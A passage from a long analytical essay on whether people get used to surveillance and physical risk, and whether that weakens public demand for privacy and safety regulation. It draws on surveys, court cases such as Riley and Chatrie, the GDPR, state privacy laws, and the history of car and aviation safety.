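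Over the six weeks, some signs of concern faded while others grew. Participants felt more watched as the study went on, although the increase slowed. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.013 points per prompt, or 0.23 points from the first prompt to the last, more than a single reminder lowered it. Willingness to search showed no clear trend. The odds of answering a personal question fell by about 2% per prompt, or roughly a third over the whole study.

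*Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, offers a possible explanation in which each reminder makes people more guarded for a while. If the next reminder comes before they have recovered, the effects accumulate. Otherwise, people return to their starting level. The effects might have accumulated for disclosure but worn off between reminders for opinion-sharing. But recovery alone would not explain why comfort with sharing opinions rose above its starting level. People may just have got used to the researchers' questions. The topics also differed from prompt to prompt, so their order may have contributed to the trends.

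Campaigners most need to know whether the nineteenth reminder works as well as the first, and habituation theory predicts that it won't. Festic and colleagues estimate one average effect for the whole six weeks, which could reflect a steady effect or a strong one that had vanished by the end. People who happened to receive more of the tracking articles did not consistently report less comfort than those who received fewer, so there is little sign that the reminders built lasting caution.

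*DataCrumb* (2026) tested a more direct reminder in people's homes, a device that responded whenever a website was tracking them. Beforehand, participants were confident that they had tracking under control. They always chose the minimum on cookie banners or used a browser that blocked trackers, and one no longer thought about it. The device undermined that confidence and made tracking feel present instead of abstract, but its small, persistent alerts also tired people out.

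These participants had been calm because they thought they had already dealt with the problem. They had learned the wrong lesson from experience: when clicking "minimum" caused no visible trouble, they assumed it had worked. An informative signal can correct such a mistake, but if it goes off all day, people may ignore it as they do security warnings.

### What long-run surveys show

The longest American survey series mostly show concern rising as computers, cameras and online tracking spread, whereas it should have fallen if living with surveillance made whole populations less concerned. *Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2021) reviews surveys by the privacy scholar Alan Westin in which the share of Americans who said they were concerned about threats to privacy rose from 64% in 1978 to 84% in 1995. Other researchers also found a rise between 1990 and 2000.

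In 1978 most Americans also said they had never felt that anyone had invaded their own privacy. So a large part of the public was concerned about something they didn't feel had happened to them. This matters for the comparison with the home studies, because a concern that doesn't come from personal encounters won't necessarily fade as those encounters become routine.

In one series, concern did fall. The share of Americans who saw government data gathering as a serious threat to privacy rose from 1985 to 1996, then declined between 1996 and 2006. Digital records grew hugely in that decade, so this decline is the best candidate for habituation in the national figures. But the decade also included the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which trust in government rose substantially and majorities supported every type of surveillance that pollsters asked about. Support for giving up civil liberties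 later returned to roughly its earlier level. Comparing 1996 with 2006 can't show whether concern fell because people got used to data gathering or because they came to think it necessary.

These surveys also can't be combined into a single trend, because they measure different things. Being "concerned" about threats to privacy is weaker than calling one practice a serious threat, and neither is the same as refusing to trade liberty for security. After September 11, support for surveillance measures declined steadily, but the perceived threat from government data gathering was lower than in 1996. The first result alone could suggest that Americans had become less tolerant of surveillance, and the second that they had become more tolerant.

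Later polls have the same problem. In the months after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the National Security Agency, over half of Americans disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. In 2017, 76% were unwilling to share private communications with law enforcement, and in 2019 the Pew Research Center found that most thought the risks of government data collection outweighed the benefits. All three results show a majority against surveillance, but the questions differ, so they don't show whether that majority was growing.

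Goetzen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing answers about the same uses of data in 2019, 2020 and 2021, with 6,676 responses in all. Americans became less willing to let the government use their data to assess terrorism threats, and by 2021 they were also less accepting of police using genetic data to solve crimes. They became more willing to let medical researchers use fitness tracker data and to let social media data be used to detect mental health problems. Acceptance therefore rose for some purposes and fell for others, whereas general habituation to data collection should have raised it for all of them. Goetzen and colleagues suggest that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement may explain some of the changes.

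Surveying the same people repeatedly may also affect their answers. *A Longitudinal Study of Social Media Privacy Behavior* (2011) surveyed Canadians four times in two years and found growing concern about privacy. It warns that taking part four times may itself have made people more sensitive to the subject. But concern also seemed to be rising among people outside the panel, so the repeated questioning probably doesn't account for all of the increase.

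Behaviour is harder to track over many years because the opportunities to reveal information keep changing. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Technology, Age, and Shifting Privacy Concerns*, avoided this problem by using a market research survey that asked the same question about income from 2001 to 2008. The survey appeared as people left a website and let them answer "Rather not say". More than three million people responded.

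The share of respondents who withheld their income rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year, after allowing for age, sex, county, the type of website and the product in the survey. It averaged 13% across the whole period. Respondents seldom refused any other question, so general impatience with surveys probably doesn't explain the rise. People had always been guarded about their income in surveys about financial or health products, and over time they became guarded about it in surveys about groceries or films too.

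In the same data, people who spent more time online were less likely to withhold their income, but people became more guarded overall as internet use grew. A researcher who compared heavy and light users in a single year might therefore have predicted the wrong trend. Perhaps people who cared less about privacy chose to spend more time online. Or perhaps internet use made each person less guarded while something else made everyone more guarded. Each person answered only once, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Surveys that compare heavy users of AI with non-users face the same problem.

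### One device and surveillance in general

The home studies and the surveys can both be right. People do stop noticing a particular camera and tire of hiding from it, while their concern about surveillance in general holds steady or grows. One reason may be that new forms of surveillance keep arriving. Suppose each one provokes one unit of concern in its first year, and half of what remains fades every year after that. If one new form arrives each year, total concern climbs towards

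1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

and stays there, even though every individual reaction is fading. If new forms arrive faster, the total rises. Goldfarb and Tucker's finding that people began to guard their income in more and more settings fits this picture, although it doesn't prove it. The drivers who saw their cars as just another phone are evidence against it, since a new device provoked little fresh concern in them.

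People may also have become more concerned because they learned more. Goldfarb and Tucker cite a 2010 survey by Hoofnagle and colleagues in which people said they paid more attention to privacy than five years earlier, most often because they knew more about the risks. Experience with a technology can therefore raise concern, particularly when the harm is hard to see at first and becomes public later.

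Under either explanation, it is risky to predict that public concern about AI will fall once users stop noticing one AI product. If the first is right, general concern should fall only when new uses of AI stop surprising people. If the second is right, whether concern falls depends on what people find out.

The surveys are weaker evidence about how much surveillance matters to people from day to day. In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people don't ordinarily think about privacy unless something prompts them. Even a promise of anonymity can make people disclose less, because it brings up the subject. A pollster's question is also a prompt, so many of Westin's 84% may have reported a worry they hadn't thought about for weeks. In the terms used for oversight, the long-run surveys are good evidence that a *preference* for privacy has lasted, but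 reported concern could stay high while the *priority* of privacy fell. An open question about what worries people, with no mention of privacy, would measure its priority better.

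## Did acceptance of data collection weaken demand for privacy law?

Companies collected personal data on a huge scale long before most legislatures regulated it, and people kept handing the data over. If living with a technology reduces demand for oversight, demand for privacy law should have fallen in those years. Many observers thought it had, because people said they cared about privacy but behaved as though they didn't.

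### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between the concern people state about privacy and the data they give away the **privacy paradox**. *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Acquisti and Grossklags, who argued that very few people protect their information even when doing so costs little. Barnes popularised the name in 2006 with an article about young people on social networks.

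A small reward can be enough to make people act against their stated concern for privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group free pizza in return. The offer made students more likely to give genuine addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy. But the addresses belonged to their friends, so the experiment may be better evidence of how lightly people treat other people's privacy than of how they treat their own.

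Privacy concern may still affect behaviour, even though the pizza changed what students did. Dienlin and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies in which the correlation between privacy concern and sharing information online was −0.13, and a later review that put it at −0.06. Squaring these correlations shows that concern is associated with less than 2% of the variation in sharing in both cases. A study would need 762 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.13, but the median study in the first review had 300. Some studies may have reported that concern made no difference because their samples were too small.

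Dienlin and colleagues surveyed the same Germans every six months from May 2014 to May 2015 and analysed the answers of 1,403 internet users. People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less information (a correlation of −0.09), and people shared slightly less than usual when they were more concerned than usual (−0.10). There was a much stronger correlation, 0.66, between how sensible people thought it was to give out details such as their address or medical information and how often they did so. This removes much of the paradox, because someone can worry about intelligence services reading their email and still think it sensible to give a shop their address.

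The survey also tested something close to habituation. If people get used to sharing, someone who shares more than they usually do should be less concerned about privacy six months later. The estimated effect was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.10. Because the analysis compares each person with themselves over time, stable differences between heavy and light sharers can't explain the result.

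Respondents, who were 54 on average, may still have got used to sharing before the survey began, a possibility that Dienlin and colleagues raise. A very small effect could also build up over a decade. Respondents also had to estimate how much they shared, and people are poor at estimating things they do routinely.

### Satisfied users and resigned users

There are two common explanations for why concerned people give their data away, and they have opposite implications for politics.

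One explanation is that people trade data for convenience. On this view, which researchers call the "privacy calculus", a shopper weighs the loss of privacy against a discount or a better service and decides the trade is worth it. She may still tell a pollster that she is concerned, just as someone can dislike a train fare and pay it anyway.

The other explanation is the resignation that Draper and Turow describe. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) surveyed 1,506 American adults and found that 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, while 65% had come to accept that they had little control. The researchers considered the 58% who agreed with both statements to be resigned.

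If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of people would have agreed with both by chance (0.84 × 0.65), so the 58% mostly reflects how common each belief is. It doesn't show that feeling powerless stopped anyone from acting. There is better evidence against the idea that people are happy with the trade, since 91% rejected the statement that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. But that statement is easier to reject because it specifies that people don't know about the collection. A question about a discount they had knowingly accepted would probably have divided them more.

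Suppose two people click "accept" on the same cookie banner, one because she likes the free service and the other because she thinks refusing is pointless. The company would record the same consent from both. The satisfied user has no reason to want a privacy law, and might oppose one that took the service away. The resigned user may want a law more than she would if she could protect herself, because it would bind the company whether or not she read the company's terms. Ruth was in the resigned user's position when the terms of her AI agent changed.

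Polling suggests that many people are in this second position. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in May 2023, 73% said they had little or no control over the data companies collected about them, and 72% wanted more government regulation of what companies do with personal information. Together, these figures imply that at least about 45% held both views. Feeling powerless as a consumer therefore doesn't stop people from wanting rules, though it could make them doubt that the rules would work.

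Few people are purely satisfied or purely resigned. Someone may be satisfied with her map app and resigned about data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal records without dealing with her. We could infer little about whether she wanted a law on brokers from a fall in concern about the app.

### How small intrusions could weaken the law

Even if people still want privacy, the law may come to protect less of it. In 2024, three scholars of privacy and technology proposed a theory of how this happens. They call small intrusions "privacy nicks", after the phrase "death by a thousand cuts".

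A nick, such as a neighbour's doorbell camera or a summer camp's use of face recognition to sort photographs for parents, carries little immediate risk. The scholars argue that American law mostly ignores nicks because it requires a concrete harm, such as lost money, and no single nick causes one. Courts also tend to treat people who click "I agree" or go out in public as having given up their right to object. Judges usually consider one act at a time, so they don't consider the combined effect of many cameras.

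Because nothing stops the nicks, they multiply, and people get used to them. The scholars suggest that some people stop thinking about surveillance because it is everywhere, while others come to find it acceptable because it seems normal. People may also persuade themselves that it is harmless because they can't easily avoid it.

Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, American courts have asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and other parts of privacy law have adopted similar tests. If people expect less privacy, these tests protect less of it. A more serious intrusion then meets less resistance, and once people get used to that, the process repeats.

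A simple model shows why it matters what courts measure intrusion against. Suppose courts allow any practice up to 1 unit more intrusive than people expect, and each new practice goes to that limit and moves expectations halfway towards it. After ten such practices, expectations have moved 5 units and courts allow intrusions of up to 6. If courts instead measured every practice against the original level of privacy, the limit would stay at 1 however much people got used to. The scholars therefore want lawmakers to drop tests based on expectations and ban the most dangerous practices outright.

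Their theory assumes that getting used to one device carries over to another, and research on surveillance only partly supports this assumption. They acknowledge that psychologists would need long-term studies to establish how surveillance becomes normal, but argue that waiting for those studies would let the process go too far.

They also treat resignation as a result of getting used to surveillance, although a resigned person may not have got used to it. To "expect" privacy can mean to predict that one will have it or to feel entitled to it. Resigned people predict that companies will track them but still feel entitled to be left alone. If a judge goes by what people predict, resignation lowers the standard as much as habituation would, but it may not if the judge goes by what people feel entitled to.

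### Do expectations follow the law?

*Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* used a 2014 Supreme Court decision to test how easily privacy expectations change. In *Riley v. California*, the Court unanimously decided that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The researchers surveyed samples weighted to match the US census just before the decision, just after it, and one and two years later.

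Right after the decision, expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly, but only among the 40% of people who said they had heard of it. A year later the increase had disappeared. If even a surprising and widely reported decision can't shift expectations for a year, governments will struggle to lower them by announcing that they intend to watch everyone, which some judges had feared they could do.

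But privacy nicks are supposed to work gradually, through years of daily contact with cameras and apps. The researchers distinguish this from a quick response to an announcement and say they tested only the quick response. *Riley* also raised the level of protection, so their surveys don't show how people respond when protection falls.

Jacobi and Jaeger (2025), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, found that participants were significantly more likely to believe in a particular privacy right when the researchers told them that a majority of people believed in it than when they said that only a minority did. Court rulings had little effect. This suggests that surveillance could become normal without anyone's reaction fading, because people may see everyone else clicking "accept" and conclude that nobody else minds. Publicising polls that show most people do mind could have the opposite effect.

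Participants also tended to see police use of new technologies as particularly intrusive, which would fit the idea that people accept a technology as it becomes familiar. But according to slides from an earlier presentation of *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024), the sample was 118 American adults who completed the survey and the experiment in one online session. Comparing answers from a single session can't show that anyone's view of a technology changed as it aged.

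### Do courts restore the balance?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argues that the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules when a new technology gives police much more power and loosen them when it helps criminals, to restore the earlier balance. For example, police need a warrant to point a heat-sensing device at a home, but they can search a car without the warrant they would need for a house.

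If Kerr is right, nicks can't move the standard in the simple model far from its original level. He has since become more confident. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him as saying that restoring the balance is "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology".

Slobogin (2012) points out an exception in *Kyllo v. United States*, the 2001 decision on heat sensors. The Court suggested that police could look into a home without a warrant if they used technology in "general public use". This would let them use binoculars to see things that no officer could have seen in the eighteenth century. Such a rule is what proponents of the nicks theory worry about, because it removes protection as a device becomes common. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the threat to privacy would probably grow as more people acquired such equipment. However, the Court didn't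 need the remark about public use to decide the case, since it found that the heat sensor wasn't in general use.

A newer Supreme Court case, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), is a better test because the technology was already routine. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google hand over data on phones near the bank. The data came from Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. More than 500 million people had turned it on. The data helped police identify Chatrie, and the government argued that he had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google.

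The Court disagreed, and held that people don't give up their privacy against the police "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It also rejected the argument that two hours of data were too little to count, because it had never limited the Fourth Amendment to intrusions that go "too far". Both parts of the decision count against the nicks theory, because the majority refused to treat a widespread habit as consent and protected people against a fairly small intrusion.

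The government had also pointed out that most users chose not to turn Location History on. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority rejected participation rates as a measure of consent, partly because no one could say whether the line should be at 50% or 75%. That reasoning makes it harder for a change in habits to weaken a right. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices might not work correctly without it, yet most never did. These users hadn't simply got used to saying yes, though some may have ignored the prompts without thinking about privacy.

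The vote was 6–3. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would have protected location records as a person's own "papers and effects" instead of asking what privacy people expect. A property-based rule would be less vulnerable to changing habits, although a court would still have to decide who owns the data.

The courts were slow, however. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Court ruled in 2026, Google had already moved Location History from its own servers to people's devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Kerr thinks the Court should generally wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early rulings are likely to be wrong. But waiting also gives people more time to get used to a practice and police more time to rely on it.

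Other courts don't always restore the balance either. The lawyer Fallon cites a Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches. *Chatrie* may lead judges to reconsider such decisions, but it doesn't settle the question, because it concerned location data rather than searches.

Kerr's argument also leaves out most commercial data collection, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. After *Chatrie*, police normally need a valid warrant to get location records from a coffee chain's app, but the decision doesn't stop the chain from collecting them, so limiting that collection requires legislation.

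### Were the early fears mistaken?

Some critics of privacy law accept that people get used to new technology and see this as a good thing. *Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that campaigners exaggerate the risks of new technologies, the press spreads the alarm, and people calm down once they understand the products. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro 2015) describes the stages as running from "Trusting Beginnings" through "Rising Panic" and "Deflating Fears" to "Moving On". On this account, concern falls because people learn from experience, and laws passed during the panic will be bad.

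This does describe some cases. Portable Kodak cameras once caused a privacy scare, and most people now carry a camera in their pocket. In *Privacy paradox*, Wittes and Liu (2016) use the title phrase in a different sense, arguing that people worry about the privacy they lose to technology while overlooking the privacy they gain. Someone who looks up an embarrassing illness online no longer has to ask a librarian for a book about it. If users gradually notice such benefits, they have good reason to worry less.

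The evidence for a general cycle is weaker. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* reports that in a 2005 survey, 15% agreed with employers using cameras to prevent theft and 43% disagreed, while in 2016, 54% of Americans found such cameras acceptable and 24% did not. It also compares the 52% who worried in 2004 about how much information supermarkets collected with the 32% who considered loyalty cards an unacceptable trade in 2016. But the same shopper could worry about a loyalty card and still accept the discount. ITIF acknowledges that the surveys used different methods.

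ITIF also notes that in 2016 people were more accepting of older technologies, such as electronic health records, than of newer ones, such as smart thermostats that share data, and takes this as a sign that acceptance comes with time. However, a survey of familiar technologies leaves out those that people rejected, so the older ones that remain can look acceptable even if nobody changed their mind. ITIF itself reports that seven in ten consumers would not use Google Glass, glasses with a camera, because of privacy concerns, and Google discontinued it.

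Regulation could also explain some of the acceptance. American hospitals have had to follow federal privacy rules for health records since 2003, so patients may be comfortable with electronic records partly because the law protects them. In that case, the early fears led to rules that dealt with the problem, and people's later calm would not be evidence that the rules were unnecessary.

Press coverage is a poor measure of public fear. Castro charts the number of articles published from 2000 to 2015 about privacy and RFID, the radio tags that shops use to track stock. Journalists could lose interest in a subject while their readers stay worried, or stop writing about it because companies have changed their plans.

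The nicks theory and the panic cycle both predict that concern will fall as a technology spreads, but they differ on whether people are right to relax. Long-run surveys mostly show that concern about surveillance in general didn't fall, which is evidence against both. Each may still be right about particular products.

### The record of privacy legislation

Americans' support for privacy rules has stayed high. In 2019, Pew found that 75% wanted more regulation of what companies could do with personal data. In 2023, 72% wanted more and only 7% wanted less. Support was high in both parties, at 78% among Democrats and Democratic leaners and 68% among Republicans and Republican leaners. The surveys show no sign of a collapse in support, though they cover only four years and don't measure how high a priority people gave to regulation.

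Legislators also passed more privacy laws as data collection grew. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The GDPR gives people in the European Union rights over their data and requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, to use that data. The proposal came from officials rather than a mass movement. Companies lobbied hard against it, and members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments.

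Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance began in June 2013. The European Parliament backed the GDPR in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, and it took effect in May 2018. The leaks probably helped its supporters overcome lobbying against it, but public attention soon faded. Dienlin and colleagues cite research by Preibusch showing that searches for privacy topics and tools rose after the leaks and returned to their earlier level within two weeks. A scandal can evidently help pass a law even if most people soon stop thinking about it, provided officials already have a proposal ready.

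California's law owes more to one campaigner, Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who spent about $3 million of his own money to get a privacy measure onto the state's 2018 ballot. In March of that year, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June with no votes against, after Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if they acted in time. They had a strong incentive to do so because a measure passed by voters would have been much harder for them to amend.

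In November 2020, 56% of California voters approved a second measure from Mactaggart, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. This is better evidence than a poll because voters were choosing an actual law, after two decades of heavy internet use. The 44% who voted no weren't all opposed to privacy rules, since some civil liberties groups had campaigned against the measure because they thought it was too weak. But someone had to pay to put the question on the ballot, so the result doesn't show that voters would have demanded a law without being asked.

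By the end of 2024, 19 American states had comprehensive privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's narrower one, all passed in 2018 or later. They were not all separate victories for public opinion. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had drafted an early version of Virginia's law, which became a model for several other states. Companies may support a mild state law to prevent a stronger one. Congress considered broad federal privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither, although most of the public wanted more regulation.

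Officials or wealthy campaigners used scandals to push for privacy laws. Public support made it easier for politicians to vote for these laws and risky to vote against them, but it seldom started the push.

### Laws that exist but change little

As people got used to data collection, public support for privacy law held steady and governments passed many new laws. Getting used to the practice therefore does not appear to have destroyed demand for regulation. It is less clear that the laws reduced how much data companies collect.

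In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the GDPR took effect. In the first week after it did, the websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. The websites may have reacted to the threat of fines and relaxed when regulators issued few, or they may have learned how to use the same companies legally. The number of outside companies is only a rough measure of data collection, since a single large company can gather more data than ten small ones.

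*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found a more lasting effect. It used records from a cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. Privacy law can change what firms do, then, even if people browsing the web notice little difference. But the study covers data of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much less the firms knew about any individual.

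One reason for the limited effect is that these laws often rely on people to protect themselves. European websites repeatedly ask visitors for consent, which does little for people who click through the banners without reading them, as they do with security warnings. California's law lets residents tell companies not to sell their data, but residents who are resigned to data collection and think opting out is pointless get little from that right. Both groups may support privacy law as strongly as ever, but they weaken its effect after it passes by not using its protections.

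People had asked for privacy rules but got ones that required too much of them, so continued data collection after 2018 doesn't show that they had stopped caring. A law that limits collection by default avoids this problem. When Google moved location records to people's own devices, it protected even users who had never read a privacy notice.

Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use a single form to ask every registered data broker to delete their records, instead of finding and contacting hundreds of companies. Such an easy, effective control should prompt people who had resigned themselves to data collection to act. If many use it, their earlier inaction probably didn't mean that they were content. Low use would be harder to interpret, because many people may not have heard of the form.

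## Do people get used to physical danger from useful technologies?

Data collection seldom injures anyone visibly, so lasting concern about privacy may be a poor guide to how people react to technologies that can kill. Cars and planes have killed people in public for more than a century, and most people have kept using them. If familiarity with a useful machine weakens demand for safety rules, we should see that effect with cars and planes.

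### What makes a risk frightening

In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine characteristics. These included how new the risk was and how far people could avoid harm through their own skill. Two dimensions explained most of the differences between hazards. The first, **dread**, is high for hazards that provoke gut fear and could kill many people at once. The second, **unknown risk**, is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to do harm.

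This is the psychometric model of perceived risk. Slovic later reported that the more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want it regulated. Unfamiliarity tends to have the same effects, but less strongly. The model therefore gives some support to the worry about AI, since any technology becomes more familiar with time, though people may not come to dread it less.

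In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans in 2013. Participants rated the same 30 hazards as older and better understood than the 1978 group had, yet the average dread rating was almost identical, at 2.84 out of 7 compared with 2.85. The low end of the dread scale described a risk that people "have learned to live with", so the scale comes close to measuring habituation directly. Dread was more strongly correlated with feeling unable to control a hazard (0.70) and with its potential to kill many people at once (0.68) than with its newness (0.19).

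The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer fell from half in 1978 to 26% in 2013. The instructions told participants that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation, so the question was partly about regulation. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason for the fall is that many of the hazards had become less dangerous, partly because of regulation. The samples also differed, because the 1978 participants were politically active Oregonians and the 2013 participants were paid online workers. The fall is therefore weak evidence that familiarity makes people want fewer rules.

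### How benefits make risks look smaller

People who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is less risky. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that this link depended on whether people liked the technology overall. This is odd because useful things aren't generally safer. If anything, the dangerous technologies still in use should be fairly useful, since societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

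*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether changing people's judgement of a technology's risks would change their judgement of its benefits, and vice versa. In the study, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts described the risks as high or low without mentioning benefits, or the benefits as high or low without mentioning risks.

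Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no information about benefits. But only half of the study's texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved the opposite way 45% of the time and the same way 23% of the time.

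The researchers attribute this to the "affect heuristic", in which people consult their general feeling about a technology instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points, but reading about low benefits didn't raise it. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect.

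If the same happens with AI agents, someone whose agent saves her an hour a day may come to think it less dangerous, even though she has learned only that it is useful. This would look like learning about its safety from experience. If the replication's asymmetry also holds, finding the agent less useful than she thought might not make her more worried. But participants gave their second ratings right after reading a paragraph, so we don't know whether the effect lasts or whether it changes what people want from government.

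People don't completely overlook the dangers of useful technologies, either. The Americans surveyed in 2013 rated cars among the most beneficial of the 30 technologies but also as the sixth riskiest.

### A century of cars

In the 1920s many Americans were furious that drivers were killing so many pedestrians, especially children. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* how cities held safety parades and put up monuments to dead children. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for an ordinance to require a device in every car that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

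This vote is some evidence against the theory that people must get used to a danger before they tolerate it. People were still outraged, but many voters already owned a car or hoped to buy one. The number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, giving more people a stake in driving. The industry also helped popularise the word "jaywalker", which put the blame on pedestrians. Children born in the 1930s are an example of normalisation, because they grew up with streets dominated by cars and had no earlier alarm to get over.

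People also had some reason to relax. Crashes killed about 24 people per 100 million miles driven in 1921 and 5.5 in 1966. But Americans drove so much more that annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to 51,000, and the average American's chance of dying in a crash roughly doubled. A driver who judged by the safety of each trip would have missed that increase.

During those decades, governments licensed drivers, set speed limits and installed traffic lights, but mostly left the design of cars to manufacturers. Then road deaths rose by 40% in the five years to 1966. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed dangerous designs, and the president of General Motors had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a single vote against it. The act let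 the federal government set safety standards for new cars.

Americans had lived with cars for two generations by then, so long familiarity doesn't rule out a strict law. Nader fits Sharot and Sunstein's description of a dishabituation entrepreneur, but he also taught many people that manufacturers could have prevented many of the deaths. Opinion probably changed at least partly because of this new information.

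Drivers had less patience with rules that interfered with their own driving. Under a federal rule, many 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement in 1974, though the standards for manufacturers stayed.

More recent evidence suggests that people still judge cars by a different standard. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, randomly gave 2,157 British adults one of two sets of statements that differed only in a few words. In one group, 75% agreed that people shouldn't smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe in the fumes, while in the other, only 17% agreed with the same statement about driving. The researchers coined the word "motonormativity" for the shared assumptions that they think lead people to excuse harm from cars.

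The two statements aren't really equivalent. A smoker can walk to a quieter street, whereas a ban on driving in populated areas would stop deliveries and keep many people from getting to work. Some respondents may have considered those consequences before answering. An American version by Tara Goddard partly deals with this objection because it also asked about workplaces, which are also useful. According to Streetsblog USA's *Car Dependency is a Public Health Threat* (2024), Americans were more willing to excuse harm from cars than danger from poorly regulated workplaces. But each survey took place at a single point in time, so neither can show that people lowered their standards for cars as they got used to them.

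Smoking is also a counterexample to the idea that familiarity protects a danger from regulation. It is older than driving, and many Britons remember people smoking in offices and on buses, which they once treated as normal and now support restricting. One difference from driving is that most households have a car, while most Britons don't smoke and get nothing in return for breathing other people's smoke.

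### Why flying stayed under strict oversight

Commercial flying is also old and routine, yet governments regulate it much more strictly than driving. The 2013 ratings suggest why the public might want that:

| Rating by 75 Americans | Cars | Commercial planes |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the risk (7 = old) | 5.70 | 5.47 |
| Personal control (7 = controllable) | 4.41 | 2.68 |
| Deaths at once (7 = catastrophic) | 4.10 | 6.00 |
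| Dread (7 = high) | 2.56 | 4.49 |
| Overall risk of death (10 = the least risky activity) | 50 | 34 |

Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought planes were less risky than cars but dreaded them much more. They considered the two risks about equally old, so the newness of flying can't explain the difference. A plane crash kills many people who could have done nothing to prevent it. Car crashes killed about 39,000 Americans in 2024, but mostly one or two at a time.

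Aviation oversight also depends less on public pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, must investigate civil aviation accidents and determine their probable cause. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines whether or not the public is thinking about crashes. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the victims' families lobbied for stricter pilot training, and Congress passed a law in 2010 that led to a requirement of 1,500 flight hours for most new airline pilots. The requirement survived almost 16 years without another American airline crash on that scale, despite regional airlines' efforts to loosen it.

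The comparison between flying and driving is imperfect. Most people fly at most a few times a year, so they have less chance to get used to the danger than drivers do, and their reaction to it can recover between flights. Passengers also don't have to change their behaviour much when the government tightens rules on pilot training or aircraft design. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of accident and how much from strict rules requiring little effort from passengers.

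A permanent regulator can become complacent too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Passengers' dread of crashes hadn't stopped oversight from weakening in a technical process few knew about.

### Self-driving taxis

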